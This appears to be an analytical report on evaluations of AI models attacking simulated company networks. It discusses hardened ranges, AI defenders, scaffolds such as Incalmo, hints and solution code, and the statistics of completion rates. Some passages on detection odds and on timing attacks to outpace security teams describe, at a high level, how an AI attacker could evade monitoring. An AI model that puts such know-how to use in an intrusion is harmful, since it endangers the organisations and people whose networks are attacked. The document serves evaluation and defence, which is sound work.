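These sources may make the average network look worse than it is. Organisations tend to contact the NCSC after something has gone wrong, and the agencies publish advisories about weaknesses more often than about networks that held up well. This bias would be a serious problem for an estimate of how many companies are weaker than Zero Energy, but it matters less here because the premise requires only that some are.

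The premise that nothing missing from the range would stop the models is much weaker. A real attacker first has to get into the network. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's report began through internet-facing applications, phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. Zero Energy tested none of these as a way in from outside. Real companies may also have a security team on watch, and most rely on cloud identity services that the range did not include.

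All 23 successes also came from one network. They are strong evidence that the models can reliably find a way through Zero Energy, but repeating a test on the same network adds little evidence about other networks. Another hardened network might have no accidental route, or one that depends on a kind of system the models struggle with. A few runs on each of five hardened ranges by different designers would be better evidence of how the models perform on other networks than a hundred more runs on Zero Energy.

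Some differences make a real company easier to attack than the range. The models managed without employees to deceive, neglected old servers, or carelessly stored passwords (the designers planted none), and a typical company has all of these. The obstacles missing from the range are unlikely to stop the models at every company, but the range alone cannot show how many companies they would protect.

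AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. That barrier may not last. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027, based on AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards.

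### The NCSC's reading

Haigh warned in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks.

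The two statements are consistent because they are about different companies. Zero Energy could show that AI can defeat any hardened organisation only if it were at least as difficult as the best-protected networks in the country with their security teams at work, and it plainly was not. It only has to be harder than the least-protected networks to show that AI can compromise some companies. The omissions from the range matter less in that comparison, because a poorly protected company is likely to have little monitoring and few strict settings too.

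If the engineering firm has a single domain for everything, a file server that no longer receives updates, and no IT staff on duty after six, its network is weaker than Zero Energy at nearly every point where the two can be compared. A group that already had access to that network would have good reason to expect a model like GPT-6.2 Astra to reach the designs. Zero Energy is weak evidence, however, of how the model would do against a bank with current updates, separate forests, cloud-based login checks and a security team that works through the night.

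Haigh gave no figure for the share of networks at risk, and the evidence would not support one. Estimating it would require knowing how protection varies across UK companies and how a model's completion rate falls as protection improves. Zero Energy provides that rate at one level of protection. The NCSC is well placed to compare the range with real networks because it knows the range and many of those networks. It also has a mandate to persuade organisations to improve their defences, which Haigh's post urges them to do.

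His advice applies whatever the exact share is. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, update or monitor. He said that none of the measures he recommended is new. Several would remove the neglected systems and weak settings that make an ordinary company an easier target than Zero Energy.

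## Whether anyone defends the network

After Zero Energy, the NCSC also advised organisations to monitor their networks continuously and to plan how they would isolate an intruder. Nobody did either of these things on the Zero Energy network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh warned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, the people who watch an organisation's network and investigate alerts.

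People call a network "defended" when it has anything from logging software to a team that removes intruders. The scale below sorts networks by what happens after an attacker does something suspicious.

| Level of defence | What follows a suspicious action | Ranges at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower |
| Unread logs | Software records it, but nobody looks | The two exercises in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, without defenders |
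| Automated protection | Software on the machine may block it | Zero Energy |
| Monitoring team | Somebody investigates the alert | None of the ranges named here |
| Eviction | A team or AI system shuts the attacker out | The same two exercises, with AI defenders |

The scale describes the response to an attack, while hardening describes the state of the network beforehand. The two can vary independently, so a carefully configured network may have nobody watching it.

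Automated protection is also becoming harder to distinguish from an active defender. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes leading commercial endpoint products as systems whose autonomous AI components work alongside the customer's own rules, and increasingly in place of them. "Endpoint protection" could therefore mean a program that blocks known malware or a system that decides for itself how to respond. Evaluators need to state which product they used and what they allowed it to do.

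### Why defence changes the task

On an undefended range, a failed attempt wastes some tokens and a little time. AISI noted in April that its ranges had no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. A model can try one account after another, and most of its mistakes don't matter if it keeps going. When a team is watching, any of those attempts may end the attack. The attacker has to judge whether each action is worth the risk, and sometimes the best choice is to wait. A completion rate from an undefended range is weak evidence of how well a model makes such choices, because the model had no reason to make them.

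Even a small risk of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. The following illustrative calculation starts from the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's 60% completion rate on The Last Ones and adds hypothetical defenders. They have the same chance of detecting the attacker at each of the 32 steps, independently of the other steps, and they end the attack as soon as they detect it.

| Risk of detection per step | Chance of staying unseen for 32 steps | Completion rate |
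| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |

The last column is the chance of staying unseen multiplied by 60%, which assumes that the runs that would have succeeded are as likely to be detected as the rest.

A step can also take several attempts. If each step takes three attempts, and each attempt carries a 2% risk of detection, the defenders get 96 chances to notice and the completion rate falls to about 9%.

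Other complications favour the attacker. For example, detection may come too late. If the defenders need as long to respond as the attacker needs for eight steps, an alert during the last eight steps makes no difference. At a 5% risk of detection per step, this raises the completion rate from 12% to about 18%.

How often defenders react in time depends on the attacker's speed and the defenders' working hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. If it attacked the engineering firm at 6 p.m., just as the IT staff went home, the median run would end shortly before 9:30 the next morning, and its fastest run would end before midnight. An attacker trying to avoid detection would probably need longer, but it could start on a Friday and use the weekend. According to Diario TI, Haigh said that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders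 react in time.

The risk of detection also changes during an attack. An attacker that learns which actions trigger alerts can avoid them, while defenders who have found one compromised machine will look harder for others.

Finally, the risk differs between victims. If half the firms under attack have a 5% risk per step and the other half have nobody watching, the overall completion rate is about 36%, and most of the successes come from the unwatched firms.

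### What happened when AI defenders joined

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the April 2026 study in which an AI attacker succeeded in two undefended exercises, repeated both with an AI defender. One exercise simulates a company. The other is a military intelligence scenario that simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender ran on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. The defender had a plan of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring system, and it started 30 minutes before the attacker.

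| Exercise | Defender | Machines taken | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Enterprise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Military | None | 16, some outside the planned 15 | About 48 h over several sessions |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

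In the military exercise, the Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. In the enterprise exercise, the same model changed the passwords on the domain but left the default passwords on its own monitoring tools. The attacker got into those tools and still took control of the domain, though it took almost three times as long.

These results are weaker evidence for AI defence than they appear in the table. Each defended row is a single run, while the undefended enterprise row is the attacker's better session of two. In the other session, some workstations crashed and the attacker took 6 of 13 machines, the same number as against the Opus defender. The longer time is therefore better evidence of the defender's effect than the smaller number of machines taken.

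The military comparison has a similar problem. Without a defender, the attacker had only three machines after a session of just over four hours, and eight after another session of more than eleven hours. The defended runs, in which the attacker took no machines, stopped in under seven hours. It would be fairer to compare that result with the few machines an unopposed attacker might have taken in the same time than with the 16 it took in two days.

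The military run with alias2-mini hardly tested a defender. The model put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack, and it monitored the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, already in place, provided most of the protection. A run can therefore include an AI system assigned to evict the attacker and still mainly test protections that were set up beforehand.

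The researchers also placed defenders on two simpler simulated networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, where the attacker had an hour to collect flags. Without defenders, the attacker collected 6 of 6 flags on one and 20 of 30 on the other. A single defender on one machine made only a modest difference. With a defender on every machine, or one defender controlling all the machines, the attacker collected no flags.

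On the larger of these networks, though, the successful defenders blocked traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. The score counted only captured flags, so defenders lost no points for cutting off the company's own staff and customers. A real security team has to stop the intruder and keep the business running, which is much harder.

### Twenty runs against a defender

In *Synthetic APTs* (June 2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues returned to the enterprise and military exercises with an AI defender in every run. They mainly wanted to know whether investigators could still identify hacking groups by their methods if those groups used AI. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate each of five documented state-linked groups, and ran each imitation in both exercises, once against each of the two defender models. The 20 runs lasted about six hours each, including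 the defender's 30-minute head start.

The attacker won all ten enterprise runs, taking between 2 and 12 machines. It won none of the ten military runs; the researchers classed nine as defended and one as a draw.

Balassone and colleagues count a range as compromised if the attacker gains administrator-level control of the domain or takes at least three machines through lateral movement. They count it as defended if the attacker takes no machines, or takes one and cannot move on. Taking two machines without controlling the domain fits neither definition, and the researchers scored two such runs differently. In one enterprise run, the attacker took two firewalls and got no further, and they recorded a compromise. In one military run, the attacker took two machines, after the defender's session had ended, and they recorded a marginal defence.

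The enterprise result looks less one-sided if success means controlling the domain. The paper describes full domain control in only two of the five runs against the Opus defender. In another run, the defender changed the important passwords in time, and the attacker held three machines. "Ten out of ten" is correct only under the paper's broad definition of compromise, and even then one run doesn't fit the stated rule.

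The enterprise runs give better evidence that the quality of the defender matters. The attacker took over 4.6 machines on average when Opus was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. Both sets of runs used the same attacker, the same range and the same five imitated groups. Five runs per defender is a small sample, but this comparison is much fairer than one between single runs of different lengths.

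Detection was a poor predictor of the outcome. The fastest defender detected the attacker after about eight minutes, but the attacker still took all 12 machines, including the defender's own. In three enterprise runs, the defender never noticed the attacker. Some defenders locked themselves out with their own security changes. Changing the factory-set passwords on the security tools before the attack helped more than anything the defenders did during it. My illustrative calculation would be wrong here, because I assumed that detection ends the attack.

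The researchers conclude that the network's layout decided every outcome, because the military range separates its sections much more strictly. That may be right, but the military range also had stronger passwords, and an attacker had needed about 48 hours there even with no one defending the network. The researchers argue that longer runs would have changed nothing, since the attackers had no new approaches left and were repeating earlier ones. In the April study, however, the attacker on the undefended network also had several incomplete sessions before it succeeded.

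Both studies probably make detection look easier than it would be against a skilled human. In the April study, the researchers told the attacker to be stealthy, but it still set off large numbers of alerts, and they acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better than they are. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, is also old by the standards of late 2026. It never finished The Last Ones, and the Astra models are far stronger.

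*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult as models improve, because defenders can use the stronger models too. That would keep the test useful for comparing attackers with defenders, but it would make results harder to compare over time. If the completion rate stays at 30% for a year while both sides improve, a firm that has not changed its defences is in more danger than before. To measure that danger, evaluators need to keep the defender fixed.

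### Detection tools in other tests

AI developers have also begun to include defences in their own tests, though usually fixed ones rather than defenders who respond to the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) cautions that the company's cyber range did not yet represent a hardened target whose defences and monitoring could detect and disrupt the model. OpenAI therefore treats strong results on its cyber tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence of high capability.

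Some scenarios in that range do appear to involve security tools. OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarised the system card, gives GPT-5.3-Codex a combined pass rate of 80%, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and describes the three unsolved scenarios as complex tests of evading defences. If that description is accurate, the model failed mostly where it had to get past a defence, so the 80% is a poor guide to how it would do on a protected network. But a vendor's summary is weak evidence for this.

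Irregular tests whether a model can avoid detection separately from whether it can complete an attack. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, the model had an average success rate of 49% on evasion tasks but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex did not complete any either, according to its own *Model Evaluation* from Irregular.

By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed 23 attacks on a network with endpoint protection on each machine. Automated protection, at least as AISI had set it up, therefore no longer reliably stops the best models. In a passage that Mathur quotes, AISI says a real attacker would also have to "avoid or outpace" any security team that was monitoring and responding. The Zero Energy runs cannot show whether the models could do that.

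### Does an undefended run count as end-to-end?

One view is that an attack is incomplete if nobody tries to stop it. Avoiding defenders is part of a real intrusion, and ATT&CK devotes two tactics to it. Professional testers take the same view. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* explains that the agency's red teams simulate attacks on real organisations to assess how well those organisations detect and respond to them. A red team could not assess this if it first switched off the client's monitoring.

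The opposing view is that many victims have nobody monitoring their networks, so a range without defenders is a realistic test of attacks on them. If a model copies the engineering firm's design database overnight, the theft has succeeded even though the model never had to hide. Requiring the model to get past a security team would hold it to a higher standard than many human criminals have to meet.

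The second view is right about the term "end-to-end". A run can complete every phase between its stated start and objective whether or not anyone defends the network. But the claim has to include the level of defence as well as the starting position. "End-to-end on an undefended network" accurately describes the results on The Last Ones, and AISI suitably limited its conclusion, writing that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

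The first view is right that success against a firm with nobody watching its network does not imply success against one with a security team on duty. Even a small firm may pay an outside company to monitor its network. To estimate the danger to companies in general from a test on an undefended network, one therefore needs to know how many companies have someone who would notice an attack and act in time.

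### Counting alerts afterwards

Evaluators can get some of this information without a live defender by installing ordinary monitoring tools on the range and checking, after the run, which alerts the model set off. This is cheaper than having a security team on hand for a 40-hour run and makes it easier to treat every run the same way.

The timing of the alerts is more useful than their number because it lets a single set of runs estimate how often attacks would succeed against victims that respond at different speeds or not at all. Suppose a model completes six of ten runs. Two of the six set off no serious alert. In three, a serious alert comes less than an hour before the end, and in one, it comes twelve hours before. With nobody watching, the completion rate is 60%. A team that needs an hour to respond would have stopped one of the six attacks, lowering the rate to 50%. A team that responded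 instantly would have stopped four, lowering it to 20%.

The method is limited because analysts have to decide afterwards which alerts a team would have taken seriously. On a range with no real users, almost everything the attacker does stands out, while in a busy company the same alert might be one of hundreds that day. *Synthetic APTs* also shows that a defender can notice an attack within minutes and still lose the whole network.

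The alerts also can't show whether the attacker would have given up or found another way in after being blocked. If the model can infer that nobody will respond, it has no reason to be quiet, so its alerts may make it look clumsier than it would be in a real attack. Evaluators could reduce this problem by telling the model that a serious alert will end the run, and ending the run if one occurs. That would be a harsh test, because real defenders miss alerts and respond slowly, but it would show whether the model can avoid detection when it has a reason to.

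## Scaffolding, hints and human help

Whoever tests an AI system on a range gives it at least an objective, a machine to work from and software that runs its commands. In AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, for example, staff "explicitly directed" the model to attack.

Beyond that minimum, the amount of help varies enormously, and reports of "autonomous" attacks often merge kinds of help that have little in common.

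| Kind of help | What the model no longer has to do | Useful on another network? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary security tools | Write its own scanning and login software | Yes |
| General agent loop | Run commands and keep a record of the results | Yes |
| Layer that turns orders into commands | Work out how to carry out each step | Depends on what its authors built in |
| Sub-agents | Handle every part of the attack in a single thread | Yes |
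| Hints about this range | Find the route | No |
| Ready-made solution code | Write much of the attack | No |
| A human who steers | Decide when to drop a lead or change plan | Depends on what the person knows |

Suppose the criminal group at the engineering firm has an AI agent running on the employee's laptop. A network scanner would help the agent at any firm, but a note naming the folder that holds the file server's password would help it only at this one. Only someone who had already searched the network could have written that note.

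Whether human steering gives away part of the attack route depends on what the person knows. When an agent has spent three hours on a dead end, a person who knows nothing about the network can tell it to look elsewhere without revealing the route. The same advice from someone who designed the range or watched earlier runs would almost always reveal part of it.

### Incalmo and MHBench

The most informative case from 2025 is Incalmo, a toolkit for attacking whole networks with ordinary language models. According to Anthropic's summary that June, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic developed it. They tested it on MHBench, a set of simulated networks they had built. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses), treats the work as the representative benchmark for attacks across many machines.

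The early version of MHBench had ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. One recreates the layout, services and weaknesses of the US credit bureau Equifax at the time of its 2017 data breach, as far as public reports describe them. It has 50 machines, and the attacker has to copy data out of 48 databases. In another, inspired by the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company, the attacker has to gain control of 15 devices that operate industrial equipment. A simpler network is a chain of 25 machines, each holding a login for another.

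On the Equifax network, the attacker starts on its own machine outside the target and knows only a range of network addresses. This test therefore includes initial access, unlike The Last Ones. Nobody defends any of the networks.

With only a command line and the usual tools, no model completed any of the ten networks. The best result was a single file that Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied from the chain. To find out why, the researchers mapped the states an attacker must pass through on each network, such as having found a server or taken control of it. The models reached between 1% and 30% of these states, depending on the network. On the two networks studied most closely, 47% to 90% of the models' commands were irrelevant to any workable route, and 6% to 41% of the relevant ones contained errors. These errors also led to poor decisions later, as when a model ran a scan with the wrong settings,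 found no weakness, and abandoned the machine instead of correcting the scan.

Incalmo removes most opportunities for such errors. The model chooses from five orders: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain higher permissions, or copy data out. Programs that don't use AI turn each order into working commands. Two other services help the model plan. One records every machine, login and weakness found so far, and the other uses that record to work out possible routes to a target.

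For example, if the model tells Incalmo to move to a web server, Incalmo looks up the server's known weaknesses, finds a matching attack in its library, runs it and returns the result, so the model doesn't write any of the attack itself.

With this help, models fully completed five of the ten networks and achieved part of the goal on four more. Four models reached over 99% of the states on the Equifax network, up from 0.8% without the toolkit. The researchers gave each of nine models five trials of up to 75 minutes per network and reported the best results, so a network counts as completed if any one of 45 runs completed it. Only Claude Haiku 3.5, on the Colonial Pipeline network, succeeded fully in all five trials.

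The attacks were quick and cheap. On the Colonial Pipeline network, models took control of all 15 devices in 12 to 18 minutes. Sonnet 3.5 emptied the 48 Equifax databases in 54 minutes, even though it wasted some of that time because its first order was to gain higher permissions on its own machine, where it already had them. The most expensive attack cost about $15 in model use.

### Which part of the toolkit mattered

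In an ablation study, the researchers removed parts of Incalmo one at a time. When they replaced the five orders with 19 more detailed actions, none of the nine models achieved even part of a goal on any network. When they kept the orders but hid the two planning services from the models, some attacks still succeeded, though each model they tested this way did worse on one to five networks. The orders and the programs that carried them out therefore mattered most.

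The Incalmo toolkit mattered more than model size. On nine of the ten networks, small models with Incalmo outperformed larger models without it. On the chain network, the small Haiku 3.5 copied all 25 files with Incalmo, while the larger Sonnet 3.5 copied only one without it.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced Incalmo's conventional programs with sub-agents, which were copies of Sonnet 3.5 that each had up to ten interactions to carry out an order. With sub-agents in every role, the system achieved nothing on the three networks they tried, even with the same planner and five orders. When it used a sub-agent only for lateral movement, it achieved part of the goal on all three. Sonnet 3.5 could do some of the phases, but the system failed when every step depended on an unreliable component. Scores on single skills are a poor guide to whole attacks for the same reason.

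Anthropic later concluded that Sonnet 3.5 had the strategic reasoning for the Equifax attack but lacked the technical knowledge. This conclusion fits the results on the Equifax network, but the failures elsewhere on MHBench look strategic. On four networks, models often reached one goal and then stopped, even though Incalmo could have shown them further routes. On a company network with 40 machines, every model failed because none ran a second scan from inside the network.

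A simple script that issued the five orders in a fixed loop, trying every machine it found, might have avoided both mistakes. Running one would be an easy way to measure what the model contributes. If the script emptied the Equifax databases, that result would be due mostly to the toolkit.

### From ten networks to forty

By November 2025, MHBench had grown to 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. Incalmo acquired critical assets (key machines or data) in 37 of them. Earlier attack systems such as PentestGPT succeeded in only 3, even with newer models like Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost less than $15 each.

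The early result of 9 in 10 and the later result of 37 in 40 are almost the same proportion (90% and 92.5%) and measure different things, so the change shouldn't be read as progress. The 9 included 5 networks where a model achieved the whole goal and 4 where it achieved only part of it. "Acquiring critical assets" could mean all of them or only some, so the 37 can't safely be compared with either the 9 or the 5. The comparison group also changed, from models with a command line to complete attack systems designed by other researchers.

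The more useful change is that software generated 30 of the 40 networks. It gave each network two to four subnets with 7 to 15 machines each, placed goals on 30% of the machines behind the outer subnet, and randomly assigned known weaknesses and careless settings to create a route to each goal. Another program checked that every goal was reachable. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* notes that networks of many machines are relatively expensive to build and maintain, so a generator makes it much easier to test a system on networks its developers haven't studied. But all of these networks have planted paths, and recombining the same kinds of weakness doesn't test whether a system can deal with an unfamiliar kind.

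Other researchers have since used MHBench. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* took its two simpler networks from MHBench and placed AI defenders on them. Before adding defenders, the researchers compared two models as attackers on eight MHBench scenarios, and only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain an attack.

### Equifax without the toolkit

In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed the Equifax simulation in two of five trials, using only a command line and the standard tools of Kali Linux. Anthropic compared one of Sonnet 4.5's runs with two by the older Sonnet 3.5, showing who or what did the work in each phase.

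| Phase | Sonnet 3.5, command line | Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo | Sonnet 4.5, command line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the targets | Searched its own machine and gave up | Toolkit, in seconds | Model, in about two minutes |
| Recognising a weakness | Not reached | Toolkit | Model, from memory |
| Getting in | Not reached | Toolkit | Model |
| Reaching and copying the data | Not reached | Toolkit, on the model's orders | Model |

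Anthropic counts the last phase as completed in both successful runs, but it lists 48 database files for the run with Incalmo and only "2+" for the run by Sonnet 4.5. The objective on this network is to take all 48 files, so it is unclear whether the second run met it.

In the 2025 work, conventional software did the technical part of the Incalmo attacks. Within about a year, a model could do that part itself on at least one of the same networks. This result still weakens the case for dismissing the earlier attacks because they relied on a toolkit, since success with a toolkit can be an early sign of success without it.

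It is unclear how far results with the toolkit run ahead of what models can do without it. On five of the nine ranges in Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model, and the Astra models solved Zero Energy with no planted path and no hints. But the only direct comparison here, on the same network with and without the toolkit, used the Equifax network. That was a favourable case, because the entry point was a well-documented flaw from 2017, and Sonnet 4.5 recognised it and reproduced an existing attack.

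### Hints and solution code at OpenAI

In tests reported in its system cards from the summer of 2025, OpenAI varied the help differently, by giving models information about the range. For ChatGPT agent, released in July, it used two scenarios. The harder one simulates a small online retailer with a handful of connected systems, and the objective is to get sensitive data from cloud storage. OpenAI describes these exercises as "fully end-to-end", but models started with a login to one machine, so the test assumed the attacker had already broken in.

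OpenAI ran each scenario in three ways. In one, the model received only the goal and the login. In another, it also got a rough plan as a hint. In the last, it got part of the code that solves the scenario. In August, for the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI expanded the set to five scenarios, with 30 trials of each, and dropped the solution code "due to the ease of the task".

| Models | Scenarios | Solved unaided | Solved with hints | Solved with solution code |
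| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent (July) | 2 | None | None | Both, with high accuracy |
| gpt-5-thinking (August) | 5 | None | 2, infrequently | Not run |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (August) | 5 | 1, in 2 of 30 trials | 4, most of them rarely | Not run |

Solution code made a bigger difference than the table suggests. In July, OpenAI mainly measured whether a model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts for the unaided and hinted tests, but used the success rate of a single attempt for the tests with solution code. In August, it scored unaided runs over 12 attempts and hinted runs over one, which makes hints look less helpful than they were.

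The intermediate results are more useful than the totals because they show where each kind of help stopped being enough. Unaided, the July models found two of the retailer's servers and mostly got no further. With hints, they reliably found the shop's login page and the credentials for it, but lacked the technical skill to run their own commands on the server. Sonnet 3.5 had a similar gap in skill on the Equifax network until Incalmo filled it.

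The smaller GPT-5 model did better than the larger one, which OpenAI attributes to the smaller model's longer runs. The smaller model was also the first to solve the retailer scenario, but only with hints. OpenAI concluded that the result fell below the bar for significant cyber risk because the model needed this much help.

### Whether success with a scaffold counts

People who think success with a scaffold counts argue that if Haiku 3.5 and Incalmo together empty the engineering firm's database, it makes no difference to the firm which of them wrote the commands. Attackers also build their own scaffolds. In an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that became public in November 2025, the attackers mostly used ordinary open-source security tools, which they connected to the model with their own automation software. Testing a model with a worse scaffold than attackers have would understate the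 danger. OpenAI similarly calls its capture-the-flag results likely lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them.

The opposing view is that the people who built the scaffold carried out part of the attack. The early version of Incalmo had a library of nine attacks that the researchers assembled by hand, and these were enough for MHBench. Anthropic acknowledges that the team built some of the tools specifically for these scenarios, and that threatening real networks would require new ones. In the extreme case, a scaffold could contain the whole attack and the model would only have to start it.

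It matters most whether the same help would be available on other networks. The model and toolkit together completed the attacks on MHBench, and that counts as a success even though conventional software did much of the work. But that version of Incalmo would have failed to move laterally to any server whose weakness was missing from its library, however well the model planned, so its results on MHBench are weak evidence of how often it would succeed at real companies. Claude Code, a general coding agent that anyone can use, carries over to other networks much better. RAND found that models using it solved capture-the-flag challenges in under an hour each, including difficult ones that people with AI assistance had almost never solved.

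### Testing a rule

One possible rule counts a run as the AI system's own success if the scaffold is general and publicly available and the system is given no knowledge of the specific range. This rule sorts most of the cases above sensibly. It admits runs with Claude Code and runs of Sonnet 4.5 with a command line, and it excludes runs that used OpenAI's hints or solution code. It also excludes the early Incalmo because of its library, although Incalmo's five orders would suit almost any network.

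Incalmo also shows a weakness in the rule, which covers where a scaffold's knowledge came from but not how much of the attack the scaffold carries out. The researchers point out that users could extend Incalmo's library with attacks from large public collections. That version would pass because it would contain nothing specific to MHBench, yet the model would do no more of the attack than before. The rule is acceptable for testing what an attacker could do with freely available software, but testing how capable the model is also requires a control, such as running the same scaffold with a much weaker model or a fixed script.

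A scaffold can also be tuned to a range without containing any facts about it. The researchers studied how models failed on MHBench, designed Incalmo to prevent those failures, and then tested it on the same benchmark. This is a normal way to develop software, but it makes the score a better guide to performance on MHBench than on other networks. Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing the finished scaffold on networks that someone else builds afterwards.

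A model may also know the range from its training data. The Equifax network reproduces a famous breach that public reports describe in detail, so a model could have learned about the weakness and even the route. In 2025, the researchers argued that models had probably not memorised such networks, because they failed on them when working alone. That argument doesn't apply to Sonnet 4.5, which succeeded alone. To test whether a model remembers the published flaw, which would help against real targets, or just the solution to the range, evaluators could keep the flaw and change everything behind it, including the network's layout and the location of the logins.

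Requiring scaffolds to be publicly available makes sense when the worry is about beginners, who will use whatever they can download. But a government's hackers can write their own, so a test that excludes private scaffolds could underestimate them. An evaluator's private scaffold is good evidence about such attackers as long as it is general.

Real attackers sometimes know their target. A former employee of the engineering firm might have a diagram of its network, and giving the model the same diagram would be a fair test of an attack by that person. Evaluators should then list the diagram as part of the starting position, as they would a stolen login. OpenAI's rough plan is different because it describes an attack already known to work, which the former employee wouldn't have.

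The rule doesn't cover human steering. An expert who has never seen the range could correct an agent's course twenty times without revealing anything about the network, and the run would pass even if the agent would have failed without those corrections. To account for this, evaluators can record every intervention and what it changed. The attack is still the AI system's own if a person only restarts a crashed program, but if the person chooses which machine to attack next, the run shows what the person and the AI system can do together.

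## Success rates, attempts and budgets

Evaluators who agree on the starting position, the objective, the defences and the help provided may still disagree about a result if the model succeeds only some of the time. "The model can complete this attack" might mean that it has succeeded once, that it usually succeeds, or that it would succeed on its first attempt at an unfamiliar network.

One completed run is enough to show that the attack is possible, but showing that a model usually succeeds takes many runs. A claim that the model will probably succeed on its first attempt also requires a high completion rate, and it holds only if nobody has used earlier runs on the same network to improve the scaffold or the instructions.

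How much a low completion rate matters depends on the attacker. Criminals who would accept any victim can tolerate one. If a model completes 30% of its attacks and they have access to a hundred similar firms, they can expect about 30 thefts, and they lose little on the failures beyond the price of the tokens. A group that wants the designs of one particular engineering firm has a 70% chance of failing with the same model, and it can try again only if nobody at the firm noticed the failed attack.

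Retries also help only if the failure was partly due to chance. On a range that evaluators reset after each run, a model may fail because of one poor early decision and do better next time. Across real firms, though, a 30% success rate could mean that the model always breaks into three firms in ten and never into the other seven, so an attacker who targeted one of those seven would gain nothing by trying again.

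### What ten runs can show

With ten runs, the observed completion rate can be far from the underlying one, meaning the share of runs the model would complete over a very large number of attempts. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way of showing this uncertainty that copes reasonably well with small samples and with perfect scores. For s successes in n runs, with p = s/n and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

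(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Model and range | Runs completed | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The two Mythos Preview intervals overlap widely. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.37 by Fisher's exact test, so the counts don't clearly show that the newer checkpoint was better at this range. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, finds the newer version much stronger, so it probably was better at this range too. But to have a good chance of detecting a difference between success rates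 of 30% and 60% from range runs alone, evaluators would need 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint.

The difference between models is much clearer on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times. Even if Sol had failed only three times, the probability of a difference this large between two models with the same success rate would be about 0.002.

Ten runs are a good test of whether a model can ever succeed. A model with a 30% completion rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and one with a 7% rate has about an even chance. Ten failures are less conclusive, since the confidence interval for 0 of 10 goes up to 28%. Epoch AI lists every model except the newer Mythos Preview at 0 of 10 on Cooling Tower, so some of them might have finished it with more runs.

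A model needs a much higher success rate before it can be called reliable. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which introduced an open set of cyber ranges, concluded that AI systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers", although they completed a fair share of the tasks. The Astra results supersede that conclusion for at least one hardened network, but the models' reliability even there is less certain than a perfect score suggests. A model needs 16 successes in a row to put the lower end of the interval above 80%, and 35 to put it above 90%. At a success rate of 76%, an attacker with only one attempt would fail almost one time in four.

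AISI wrote that Zero Energy "was solved the first time we used it", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. But one success in one attempt is compatible with a completion rate as low as 21%. The 12 successes in 12 runs are much better evidence that the model suits an attacker who gets only one attempt.

Evaluators also need a sound rule for when to stop repeating a test. If they stop at the first success and divide one by the number of tries, a model with a true success rate of 10% will score 26% on average. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

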